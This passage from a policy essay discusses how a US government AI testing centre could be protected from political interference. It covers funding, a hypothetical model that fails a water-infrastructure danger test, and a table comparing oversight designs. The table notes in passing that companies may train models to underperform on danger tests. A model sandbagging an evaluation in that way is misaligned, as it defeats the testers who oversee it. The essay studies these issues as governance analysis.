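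The June draft also protected the centre by letting it charge developers and auditors fees and spend the money without waiting for Congress. That would help against a hostile Congress but not a hostile president. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau secure funding through the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and declined to take the next payment.

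### One delayed model, under different rules

Suppose government testers get a new model three weeks before its release. After two weeks, they find that it can help an amateur shut down a city's water supply. The company says its safeguards will prevent this. Its founder campaigned for the president, and leaders of the president's party accuse the testers of working for the company's rivals.

Testers with no legal powers, such as those at CAISI today, can tell the company and the White House what they found. If the company then releases the model on time and the public never hears about the test, the centre avoids a political fight, mainly because its findings had no effect.

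Even if Congress made testing compulsory, the result might not change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires the centre to test models before release but doesn't let it block their release. If the testers miss a deadline, the company can release the model anyway. A president could therefore defeat the requirement by understaffing the centre, which few voters would notice.

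Other choices would change the outcome more.

| Choice | What happens to the model | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger threshold fixed in advance | The agency delays it because it failed a test announced a year earlier | Officials can point to a rule they wrote before they knew who would break it | A slightly less dangerous model passes, and companies may train models to do badly on the test |
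| Automatic publication of results | The company can release it, but has to answer the evidence | Voters don't have to rely on the agency's critics to learn what it found | Attackers may learn something useful, and companies may avoid voluntary tests |
| One body tests and another enforces | The testers report, and the second body decides | The testers can keep working with companies that resent the decision | The decision takes longer, and the second body may do nothing |
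| Equal party seats | The commissioners tie, so the company can release it unless the law requires approval | Neither party can use the agency against the other's friends | The agency cannot act in the cases that divide the parties |
| A licensed private auditor | The auditor recommends fixes, which the June draft would not have forced the company to make | Politicians have a private firm to attack as well as the agency | The company pays the auditor and may look for a lenient one |

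An agency could combine several of these, but each step takes time. If a second team needs five days to repeat the test, and the enforcing body needs ten to hear the company and write a decision, the decision would come 29 days after testing began, eight days after the planned release. To prevent a release before the decision, Congress could put an automatic 30-day hold on any model that fails. The company could then go ahead unless the enforcing body had given written reasons for a longer delay. If the testers were wrong, the company would have lost up to 30 days, a long time when its rivals release new models every few weeks.

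The president could still fire the head of the enforcing body and have the replacement lift the hold. But if test results were published automatically, he would have to do so after everyone had seen them. If someone later used the model to attack a water system, voters would know who had allowed its release, which is the kind of accountability Chief Justice Roberts had in mind.

If the company's allies are in the opposition instead, the president has no reason to interfere, and the agency is in less immediate danger. But the opposition will say that he ordered the delay, and its voters may well believe it. To counter this, the agency could publish its log of contacts with the White House, and outside experts could repeat the test. It would be more convincing still if the agency had already delayed a model from one of the president's favourite companies for failing the same test.
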